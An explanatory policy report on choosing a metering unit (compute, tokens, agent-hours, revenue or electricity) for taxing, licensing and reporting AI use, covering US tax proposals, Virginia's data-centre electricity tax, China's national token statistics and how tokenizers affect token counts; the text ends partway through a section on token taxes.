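# Choosing a unit for taxing, licensing and reporting the use of AI

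## What a metering unit is and what it has to do

A government that wants to tax, license or monitor the use of artificial intelligence (AI) needs a metering unit, which is the quantity a rule counts to set a charge, trigger a licence or fill in a report. Electricity is metered in kilowatt-hours and petrol in litres, but AI has no settled equivalent. The main candidates are computing operations, tokens (pieces of text or other data, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes), hours of work by AI systems, revenue, and the amount of human work that AI replaces. These units can give very different measures of the same activity.

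### One repair, five readings

Suppose a company's billing program rejects every invoice dated 29 February. An engineer asks an AI agent, a system that works on its own towards a goal, to correct the fault. The agent searches the code, reproduces the error, edits two files, runs the tests and submits a fix after twelve minutes.

Along the way it uses 2.22 million tokens. That is ordinary, even for a two-file change, because an agent sends the whole history of the job back to the model at every step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults from the code-sharing site GitHub. Token counts ran into the millions, and what the agents read cost more than what they wrote.

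Providers keep processed text in a cache and charge less when the model reads it again. Suppose the repair took 2 million cached tokens, 200,000 tokens of new material and 20,000 tokens of the model's writing. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records, gives list prices for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, the cached tokens would cost 40 cents (20 cents per million), the new material $1 ($5 per million) and the writing 40 cents ($20 per million), for a total of $1.80.

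The amount of computing is harder to measure. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token the model has not already processed. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, the repair takes roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The company could not calculate this itself, because leading providers rarely publish parameter counts.

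Experts sorted the faults in Bai and colleagues' test set into bands by how long a professional developer would need to fix them. This fault might fall in the band from 15 minutes to an hour.

| Reading | This repair | Where the record arises | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations computed | about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | chips in a data centre | data centre operator |
| Tokens processed | 2.22 million | the model provider's servers | provider; the customer gets a total |
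| Hours run | 0.2 agent-hours (one agent-hour is an hour of work by one AI system) | the software that runs the agent | whoever hosts that software |
| Money paid | $1.80 | the invoice | buyer and seller |
| Human hours saved | 0.25 to 1 hour | no meter; somebody estimates it | nobody, unless a rule demands it |

These readings can rank the same work differently. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 44.4 hours in total and Claude Opus 5.5 for 24.9. Sol also used somewhat more tokens per attempt, yet its work cost $130 at list price and Opus's cost $328. Sol's users would therefore pay nearly 80% more than Opus's under a levy on hours, but 60% less under a levy on money paid. Human time is also a poor guide to how much work the machine does. Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation, 0.32, between experts' time ratings and the tokens that agents used. About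 one in fifteen of the faults rated "under 15 minutes" took more tokens than the average fault rated at over an hour.

### From chip to finished task

The repair passes through a chain of companies. Chips do the arithmetic in a data centre, whose operator knows how many machines ran and for how long. Large cloud companies already log how much computing each customer uses and whether it was for training (building a model) or inference (running the finished model to do work), according to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens. The model provider, next in the chain, makes the model or sells access to it, and counts and bills the tokens. The deployer, here the company with the broken invoices, then puts the model to use, and the chain ends with the finished task.

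Each company involved in an AI job sees only part of it. The data centre operator knows the machines but may not know what job they are doing. The deployer knows the job but largely has to trust the provider's token count. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), who followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, note in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the organisation paying the bill usually sees only the count. Even professional testers depend on the provider for token counts. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* uses the counts that each model's provider reports, and leaves a run out of the average when the data are missing.

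Irwin and colleagues point out that only the provider sees the whole process of generation, so it could misreport the number of tokens. Providers currently have a reason to overcount, since customers pay by the token. A token levy would give them a reason to undercount in their tax returns. Irwin and colleagues would have the data centre operator count tokens as well, so that the authorities could compare the two records. This check is much weaker where one company owns both the data centre and the model, as Google does, because the company would be checking itself even if it had the same duties.

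Anyone with a clock can record time, but the total can include minutes that involve little or no AI. The execution time in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* is elapsed time for the whole task, including reading files, running commands and waiting for the model to respond. If the billing program's tests take five minutes to run, five of the twelve minutes recorded involve little or no AI. No instrument measures human hours saved, and asking people is risky. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

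A company may also run an open-weight model, one that anybody with suitable hardware can download and run, on its own machines, so that no provider bills it for tokens. Or it may adapt somebody else's model to its own needs, which makes it unclear whether the company has become a developer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, regard such boundaries as a persistent weakness of AI taxes, because a firm can relabel a system or alter it slightly to pay less tax.

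Legislators faced these problems in 2026. In mid-May nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). By the end of August there were several, and they targeted different links of the chain. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax the gross receipts of data centre operators, a House bill that would charge data centres by the kilowatt-hour, and the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which is based on tokens. By October Wyden's plan was in draft legislative text, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as reported by Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens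 to fund jobs*, and the investor Mark Cuban proposed a token charge. Fear of job losses drove much of the hurry. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, writes Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, so mass job losses would cut the government's income just as more people needed its help.

### Reports, licences and levies

How good a unit has to be depends on what the government does with it. For reporting, an inaccurate unit can be good enough. If every firm consistently overstates its AI use by a fifth, the regulator can still see which sectors are growing. Agarwal and colleagues would accept a similarly limited role for token spend, concluding that companies can use it to account for resources but not to judge what the work was worth.

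A licence needs a threshold, the level of the metering unit at which an obligation begins, and a firm has to know before it acts whether it will cross that level. Token use is hard to predict for a single job. Bai and colleagues asked agents to inspect a fault and predict their own token use before attempting the repair. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Token use could also differ by a factor of up to thirty between runs on the same fault. Over a year and thousands of jobs, much of that variation would cancel out, though the underestimation would not, so an annual token threshold is more workable than one per job.

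A unit has to meet the strictest requirements when it is used for a levy, meaning a compulsory charge of any kind. Because each unit is charged for, firms have a financial reason to dispute any that are doubtful. An auditor must be able to recalculate the figure years later from records that the firm could not secretly manipulate. Research can use looser measurements. *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of software agents, estimated how many tokens models wrote by counting characters, at 4.0964 characters per token, and left out the cost of three runs whose logs were missing. The paper discloses both steps, and they are fine for an approximate comparison of methods, but a tax court would be unlikely to accept either. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can say what a single token is, and told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax,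 you're in trouble".

### What the levy is for

The base is everything that a levy applies to, measured in the metering unit. Faivre and Cen argue that the base should depend on the levy's purpose, and they distinguish purposes that people tend to confuse in political debate.

A government that mainly wants revenue, whether for the general budget or for people who lose out from AI, should look to tax the gains from AI through sales, profits or returns above some normal level. The tax base should be large and should not shrink sharply when taxed, but it need not track any particular harm.

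A charge meant to discourage harm needs a narrower base, as close as possible to the harmful activity. The payer must also be able to reduce that base, or the charge changes nothing. Small differences in the base matter a good deal. Faivre and Cen give the example of the strain that data centres put on local power supplies. A tax on electricity used rewards operators for using less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve rewards them for steady, predictable demand, which a utility needs when it decides how much to build.

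If the money is meant to pay for oversight, the natural base is whatever creates work for the regulator, such as training the most powerful models or using AI in high-risk settings. The sums involved are modest. According to Faivre and Cen, US appropriations for 2026 allotted up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. A low rate could cover a budget of that size, provided the revenue does not vary widely from year to year.

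One levy cannot serve all these purposes well. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. An agency funded by a charge on harmful activity would have the same problem, because its budget would fall whenever the charge reduced that activity.

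### Rates, and who bears the cost

Faivre and Cen distinguish four parts of a tax: the base, the rate, the taxpayer, who is legally liable, and the remitter, who sends the money to the government. In a sales tax, for example, the shopper is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. For the invoice repair, a law could make tokens the base, the deployer the taxpayer and the model provider the remitter. The provider would add the charge as a line on the bill it already sends.

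The rate can be a per-unit charge, which is a fixed sum for each unit counted, or a percentage charge, which is a share of a money value (economists say "ad valorem"). On the repair, a per-unit charge of 50 cents per million tokens comes to $1.11, which adds 62% to the $1.80 bill. A percentage charge of 3% of the price comes to about 5 cents. At the list prices in *TreasuryQA Bench*, the same job with the same token counts would cost 10 cents on the Chinese model GLM. The percentage charge would fall to a third of a cent, but the per-unit charge would still be $1.11, eleven times the price of the work.

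A flat token charge is largest relative to price for the cheapest models, and it grows relative to the bill as prices fall. A percentage charge avoids that, but it needs a real price. A firm that runs its own model in its own data centre makes no purchase to which a percentage could apply, so Faivre and Cen think only a per-unit charge makes sense for this kind of internal use. The name of a tax may not reveal which type it is. The "token tax" that Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the provider's billed token cost, 10 cents on every dollar in their example, so it meters money rather than tokens.

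The party legally liable for a tax may not be the one that bears its cost. Economists call the final division of that cost the tax's incidence, and it depends on how prices, wages and contracts adjust. If the law charged the provider $1.11 for the repair and the provider raised its price by 80 cents, the deployer would bear 80 cents of the tax, and might recover some of that from its own customers. When Tom Steyer proposed a token tax in his campaign for governor of California, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that it would apply to large corporate users and not to consumers. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group sceptical of new AI taxes, expects consumers to end up paying such a tax. Both could be right, since the spokesperson was describing who would owe the tax and Bray who would bear it. Passing the cost on is partly how a levy meant to discourage an activity works,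 because it raises the price for the people who want it, but it is closer to a failure when the levy is meant to move money from AI companies to displaced workers.

### Three tests for any unit

One party must be able to measure the unit, and another must be able to check the measurement. The amount on an invoice does well on this test because buyer and seller both hold a copy and, if they are independent companies, have opposite interests in the amount. Electricity also does well because utilities already meter it, though Faivre and Cen warn that separating the electricity a data centre uses for AI from what it uses for other work is much harder than reading the meter.

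One test of a metering unit is whether a firm can shrink the count without changing what it does. If a deployer has its agent read fewer files, the token count falls because the machine does less, which is what a government worried about electricity would want. If a company moves the same work from a supplier to an in-house model, taxable sales fall even though the activity hasn't changed. People can inflate counts just as easily. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top token user, and Agarwal and colleagues collect several reports, which they call anecdotal, of staff inflating their usage where employers treat it as a sign of good work.

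One test of a unit is whether it follows the risk or harm that matters. An agent could use the same 2.22 million tokens, twelve minutes and $1.80 to find a way into another company's billing system, and none of those readings would show the difference. Circumstances matter too. Faivre and Cen observe that a gallon of cooling water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one, and a uniform charge per gallon misses that. How well a unit works also depends on the harm in question. Kilowatt-hours at a site are about as close as a unit can get to measuring strain on the local power grid, but they are nearly useless for measuring lost jobs.

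## Counting compute

A government can count computing by the chips a firm owns, the hours those chips run, the operations they perform or the electricity they use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice each chip achieves 40% of that speed and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. If the chips are busy for 70% of the year and their idle power is negligible, the four counts are as follows:

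| Count | One year at this data centre | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 10,000 | owner and chip seller |
| Chip-hours used | 61 million | data centre operator; customers who rent chips |
| FLOP performed | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | usually nobody; engineers calculate it |
| Electricity drawn | 61 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) | electricity utility |

Chips are the easiest to inspect because they have a seller and an official can count them in their racks. Ramzanali lists two taxes of this kind, one on computer equipment and one on chips crossing a border. But the count is the same whether the chips run all year or sit in boxes, and a firm that rents chips from someone else has none to declare.

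Counting chip-hours deals with idle machines, but it counts an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. If a new chip does three times the work in an hour, a firm that can afford it pays a third of the charge for the same job. A fair rule would need a conversion rate for every model of chip, and officials would have to update the list each time a manufacturer released a new model.

FLOP avoid that problem because they count the arithmetic itself, but companies rarely meter them. Engineers instead estimate them, either by multiplying chip-hours by the speed the chips achieved or by calculating from the model's size and the amount of text it processed.

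### From a million tokens to a kilowatt-hour

That second method uses the rule of thumb from the invoice repair: running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token. There are two because the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and then adds the result to a running total. Only active parameters count, since many large models use a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For a million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the sum is:

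2 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁶ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A chip from the example data centre performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so the job takes it 500 seconds and uses about 0.14 kWh.

The FLOP figure is more reliable than the other two. It leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, but this is minor for short texts. The time depends heavily on the chip running at 40% of its rated speed. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At 10% of rated speed, the same 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would take 2,000 seconds, and a levy on chip-hours would be four times as high for identical arithmetic.

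### Legal thresholds count training

Legislators already use FLOP to decide which models need oversight, but not to charge for anything. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

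Two US state laws set a threshold ten times higher than the European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure. California's total includes later training, such as fine-tuning. With every chip busy, the example data centre would pass the European threshold in 29 days and the American one in 289.

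None of these thresholds counts the compute used to run a model for customers. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens of training, which is realistic given that Faivre and Cen report 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Running the model for customers takes another 10²⁵ FLOP for every 50 trillion tokens, but this is not added to the legal total. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP could serve a billion people without reaching the compute threshold, although the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

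Irwin and colleagues write that such rules use training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. However good that proxy is, a government would need a different record to tax use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went slightly beyond training by also requiring reports on computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of the example chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

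### Charges on electricity

Of the four counts, electricity is the only one a US government has begun to use to charge data centres directly. Virginia's tax appears to be the first in the country, according to Faivre and Cen. It grew out of a budget dispute over the state's tax exemption for data centres, which was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. At one point the state Senate wanted a fee on the capacity of data centres' diesel generators instead.

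The resulting law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), charges 1.1 cents per kWh from July 2026 to July 2028. It settles questions that a vaguer law would leave to the courts. If one company owns a data centre and another occupies it, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax. The utility adds the tax to the bill as a separate line. An operator that generates its own power must report its use every quarter to the state's environmental agency. The agency verifies the figure with the State Corporation Commission, which collects the tax.

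The state's general fund can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax. Anything above that, less administrative costs, goes back to the operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the tax raises $600 million when data centres use 54.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh). If they used 80 TWh, they would pay $880 million and get back about $280 million, so the effective rate would be 0.75 cents. Beyond 54.5 TWh, the tax per kilowatt-hour falls as data centres use more electricity, which works against any aim of discouraging consumption.

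Scott (2026) reports in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that the state expected about $100 million for July and August and received about $26 million. The expected sum would have put the tax on course for about $600 million a year, while the actual sum corresponds to 2.4 TWh. Late payment, disputes over which buildings are data centres, or a forecast that was too high could explain the gap, so it is too early to conclude that operators have found a way to avoid being metered.

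Virginia has also created a political risk by linking the revenue to lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state a stake in more data centres being built. The cap limits that stake, because the general fund gains nothing from consumption above 54.5 TWh.

Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a federal version in August 2026, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. It would charge 1 cent per kWh at any data centre with a capacity or peak load above one megawatt and split the revenue equally among five federal funds for purposes such as housing, conservation and roads. Her office projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year (*Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers*, 2026). That implies 176 TWh of taxable electricity, the same figure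 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave for all US data centres in 2023. Much of the current building boom came later, so the tax might well raise more.

The bill is much less detailed than Virginia's law. It imposes the tax "on each data center", which is a building, and does not specify whether the owner, the operator or the tenant owes it. It covers power generated on site, according to Salinas' office, but provides no procedure for measuring it.

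Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax would apply to gross receipts. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* suggests a "low single-digit rate". Electricity costs would affect the tax only through a minimum for the largest companies, which might otherwise report few receipts because they use their own data centres. The government would estimate their minimum receipts from part of the cost of their assets, annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. At a 3% rate and a power price of 8 cents per kWh, a company taxed on this minimum would save about a quarter of a cent in tax, ignoring the markup, for each kilowatt-hour it did not use, compared with one cent under Salinas' bill.

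All these rates are small relative to the price of AI. A million tokens on the example model use 0.14 kWh, so Virginia's tax adds about 0.15 cents. The invoice repair needed 4.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the tax is about a thirtieth of a cent on a bill of $1.80. The token charge of 50 cents per million considered earlier would have added $1.11. Real costs vary with the hardware, but not enough to close a gap of more than a thousandfold.

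### Who can check the count

A utility meter is good evidence of electricity use because the utility wants to bill for every kilowatt-hour and the customer wants to pay for no more than it used. On-site generation removes this check because the data centre operator supplies itself. Virginia's quarterly reports are an attempt to replace the check, and they will matter more if operators build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

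Cloud companies are the natural source for checking chip-hours, since they already log what their customers use. To estimate FLOP, an auditor can multiply logged chip-hours by a typical speed, but the true speed, which the operator knows, might be 10% or 40% of the rated maximum. Irwin and colleagues think a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax. They are probably right about a rough total, since chips are large, expensive and concentrated in a few places, but an exact figure for one customer or one model is harder to verify.

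Cloud logs don't cover open-weight models that a company runs on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, so that governments at least know who has them. They also suggest hardware attestation, in which a sealed part of the chip signs a statement about what the chip has run. A tax office could check the signature without trusting the owner. Researchers still have to show that attestation can work on a large scale without exposing customers' data or slowing the chips much, so a tax that started next year could not depend on it.

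### How the count shrinks or slips away

Some ways of reducing the count save real resources. A developer can build a smaller model that does the same work, or one that activates fewer parameters for each token. Either change cuts FLOP, chip-hours and electricity use. This helps a government that is worried about power supplies, but it also makes revenue from a compute tax less steady.

Lower-precision arithmetic can reduce computing time and electricity use without changing the number of operations. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second if each number is half as long. If the example model switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its million tokens might take 250 seconds instead of 500 and use much less electricity. The count would still be 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, because the rule ignores the length of the numbers. If the developer chose 8-bit whole numbers, the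 count could drop close to zero, because whole-number arithmetic isn't floating-point. California's law avoids this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

Mixed workloads are harder to deal with, because the same building may run a chatbot, store hospital records and stream films. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later help to train a model. In the Economic Forces essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks the same about video games and a phone's autocorrect. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that firms can relabel their computing or so broad that it covers everything with a processor.

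Virginia's and Salinas' taxes apply to all the electricity a data centre uses. This makes them easy to administer, but they tax data centres rather than AI. Electricity used for hospital records is taxed at the same rate as electricity used for a chatbot, while AI that runs on a laptop or in a small server room is untaxed. A firm could also avoid tax by splitting its machines among sites below one megawatt, though the saving would be modest because a site running constantly at one megawatt would owe about $88,000 a year under Salinas' bill.

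Computing can also move. A user in Richmond will hardly notice whether a chatbot runs in Virginia or Ohio, and many computing tasks could run on another continent. Faivre and Cen expect companies to seek out places with low taxes. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where AI firms are already looking for sites. The Tax Foundation warns that Wyden's proposal could push investment abroad because it leaves out foreign data centres. Wyden's staff have decided to tax data centres in space but treat whether to tax foreign ones as an open question.

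How much computing would move depends on the rate. At 1.1 cents per kWh, the tax on a chip that draws 1 kilowatt is 1.1 cents for each hour it runs. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the tax adds about half a percent, which alone is unlikely to make anyone move their computing to Brazil. The tax adds proportionally more to the electricity bill, about 14% if power costs 8 cents per kWh, and that might influence a company choosing between two neighbouring states. A tax high enough to slow AI noticeably would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

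### The case against taxing an input

Many economists object to taxing compute, even if officials could measure it perfectly, because it is mostly an input, which firms buy to make something else. Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of computing or $110 of clerks' time. With no tax, it chooses computing. A 20% tax raises the computing cost to $120, so the insurer uses clerks instead. The government collects nothing from the batch, and the economy has used $110 of resources on a job that needed $100. A tax on insurance policies would still raise money while leaving the insurer free to use the cheaper method. Economists associate this argument with Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should avoid distorting production and instead tax what consumers finally buy.

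In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply the idea to AI. They support taxes on AI services that consumers buy, including a token tax on consumer chatbots, and oppose taxes on the equipment and computing behind them. In their view, taxing compute now would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek serves unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) They would also exempt sales between businesses, because a tax on an input raises costs at every later stage of production. The invoice repair would therefore be untaxed. Albrecht remarks that this leaves just an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI.

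A compute tax may also raise too little money. Albrecht quotes Korinek as predicting that it "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant difference. On Salinas' figures, Congress would have to charge 57 cents per kWh, several times the price of the electricity itself, to raise $100 billion from 176 TWh. The waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a high rate on a small base is a wasteful way to raise money.

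This objection is weak against a charge for local damage. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If an operator pushes costs onto its neighbours, its electricity is too cheap, and a tax equal to the damage improves its decision about how much to use. Albrecht accepts the general principle but doubts that it supports a tax on compute as a whole, because firms also learn from one another's use of AI, which might justify a subsidy.

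Supporters of a general compute tax have two further replies, which Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* separates clearly, although it opposes both. Some supporters want to slow automation, and Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for doing so. These supporters are willing to give up some output in return for time to adjust, so showing that the tax reduces output does not refute their view. But they need computing to slow down rather than just move abroad, so ITIF's warning about relocation damages their case more than the comparison with steel does.

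Other supporters expect wages to stop being a workable tax base. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from Korinek and Lockwood's research for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP if capital receives 40% of income, and at most 18% if it receives 80%.

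ITIF doubts that anything like this is happening. It calculates that labour's share of income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. This is good evidence against the claim that the tax base is already collapsing, but it is a weaker guide to the future, because the worry is that AI will differ from earlier machines. Public spending could also rise while revenue stood still.

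Even if labour income does shrink, compute need not replace it as a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood would first tax consumption and any profits above a normal return. They would consider taxing the resources that AI systems accumulate only if the systems ran companies on their own and reinvested most of what they earned. There might then be too little human consumption left to tax.

A more immediate reply is that existing taxes may already favor computers over clerks. If $30 of the insurer's $110 for clerks is payroll tax, the clerks would do the work for $80, and the insurer may be choosing computers partly to avoid the tax. A tax on compute could offset some of that bias. Albrecht cites a similar complaint from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines, but concludes that Congress should fix the imbalance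 directly. A direct fix would be cleaner, but the case for a compute tax is better if Congress cannot or will not make one.

### Half the FLOP, the same website

Irwin and colleagues object instead that FLOP are an unstable measure of the work AI replaces. In their example, a model uses F FLOP to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website. The provider then improves the model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with F/2 FLOP. The website is worth as much and replaces as much human work as before, but a tax on FLOP falls by half. They argue that a tax on tokens stays the same.

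On the example model, F is 2 × 10¹⁴. Cutting the active parameters from 100 billion to 50 billion would halve it. The argument against a FLOP tax works if the alternative is a fixed charge per token. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on the website is a twentieth of a cent before and after the cut. But Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the provider's billed price. Suppose the 1,000 tokens cost 2 cents and the tax is 10%, or 0.2 cents. If competition forces the provider to pass on its savings and the price drops to 1 cent, the tax halves to 0.1 cents, just as the FLOP tax they criticise would halve. Their tax stays at 0.2 cents only if the provider keeps the savings as profit.

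The example also covers only one website, while a treasury collects tax on all of them. If the lower price leads customers to order three times as many websites, total FLOP rise by half, even though each website takes half as many FLOP to build. Efficiency gains can therefore raise or lower the revenue from a FLOP tax, which makes that revenue hard to predict.

For a government concerned about electricity, the fall in FLOP is not a defect, because the improved model puts less strain on the grid. The example counts against FLOP only if the tax is meant to track the value of the work or the jobs it replaces. A charge per token is steadier for that purpose, provided that 1,000 tokens means the same next year as it does this year.

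## Counting tokens

A thousand tokens may well correspond to a different amount of text next year, because each model's developer writes its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and can change it whenever it releases a new model.

Most tokenizers start with single characters or bytes (the small units in which computers store text) and join them into longer pieces. The maker takes a large sample of text, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, and adds the joined pair to the tokenizer's vocabulary. The maker then repeats this step, often 100,000 times or more. Suppose the sample is just "tax taxes taxed taxing". The letters *t* and *a* occur together four times, as often as any pair, so the maker joins them into *ta*, then adds *x* to make *tax*. If the maker stops there, "taxes" takes three tokens (*tax*, *e* and *s*). A few more joins would make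 it a single token.

Words common in the sample of text used to build a tokenizer become single tokens, while rare ones are split into fragments. These samples have usually been mostly English, so other languages take more tokens. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, a 2023 paper, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues compared translations of about 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Chinese took about 3.2 times as many tokens as English. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Chinese took 1.9 times as many and Shan, a language of Myanmar, took 15 times.

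OpenAI changed its tokenizer again for GPT-4o in May 2024, and published the counts for one short greeting:

| Language | Tokens, previous tokenizer | Tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |

OpenAI picked this sentence to advertise the improvement, so the average reduction is probably smaller. Still, it gives an idea of how much a count can change while the text stays the same. If a company sent the Gujarati greeting a million times, a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would come to $72.50 with the old tokenizer and $16.50 with the new one. Part of that drop reflects a real reduction in computing, since fewer tokens take less of it, but the greeting is worth just as much to the person who reads it.

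### Four kinds of token on one bill

For the invoice repair, the company paid the lowest price for cached tokens, a higher one for new input (what the model reads) and the highest for output (what it writes). Many models also write working notes, called reasoning tokens, before the answer. Providers generally bill these as output, though the customer may see only a summary or nothing at all. If 15,000 of the 20,000 output tokens in the invoice repair were reasoning, the company paid 30 cents for text it could not read.

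A flat charge per token does not reflect these differences. At the list prices used for the repair, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 2.5% to the price of output, 10% to the price of new input and 250% to the price of cached input. Cached tokens made up 2 million of the repair's 2.22 million tokens, so they would account for $1.00 of the $1.11 in tax. If the law exempted them, the tax would be 11 cents. A legislator who sets the rate but lets the regulator define a taxable token therefore leaves the regulator to make a decision that could change the tax on this repair tenfold.

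### China's national token count

China's government already publishes token use as an economic statistic. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports official figures of just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion by the end of that year. Daily use reached 140 trillion in March 2026. In July, a spokesman for China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) spoke of hundreds of trillions a day, and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put the June figure above 500 trillion.

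The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also estimated about 500 trillion tokens a day for June. JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) reports that this was nearly four times the level of December 2025. That would put December at 125 trillion or slightly more, rather than the officials' 100 trillion. The gap is small compared with the growth, but too large for a tax office to accept. Forecasts have also lagged behind the growth. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) appeared in September, but at June's pace the second half of the year alone would total 92 quadrillion.

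China's published national total adds together tokens from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other models, whose makers cut text differently. This hardly matters when use grows 500-fold in 18 months, but if growth slowed to 5% a year, one popular new tokenizer could make the total fall while use rose. At a trade fair in Guiyang, a vice-president of the technology company Ant Group and other speakers said that the number of tokens is not the same as business value and that standards for metering and pricing tokens are not yet uniform (Xiang and Gao, *“词元”何以成数博会热词*, 2026). On 20 November the head of China's National Data Administration promised to improve those standards, according to Yicai's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

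American companies choose when to publish token counts. In October 2025, Google reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. OpenAI reported 6 billion a minute, or about 260 trillion a month, but only for its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses its models. Each company also decides what to include, so these figures cannot safely be added or compared.

### Two kinds of token tax

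Mark Cuban's token tax would charge commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports, and exempt open-source models and models running on personal devices. Cuban mainly wants to save electricity. He expects the tax to make companies tokenize and cache text more efficiently and route each job to a suitable model. The revenue could reduce the federal debt or help workers displaced by AI.

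The tax would encourage caching only if the law gave cached tokens a discount. If every token counted in full, the tax on the repair would be $1.11 whether or not the provider cached anything.

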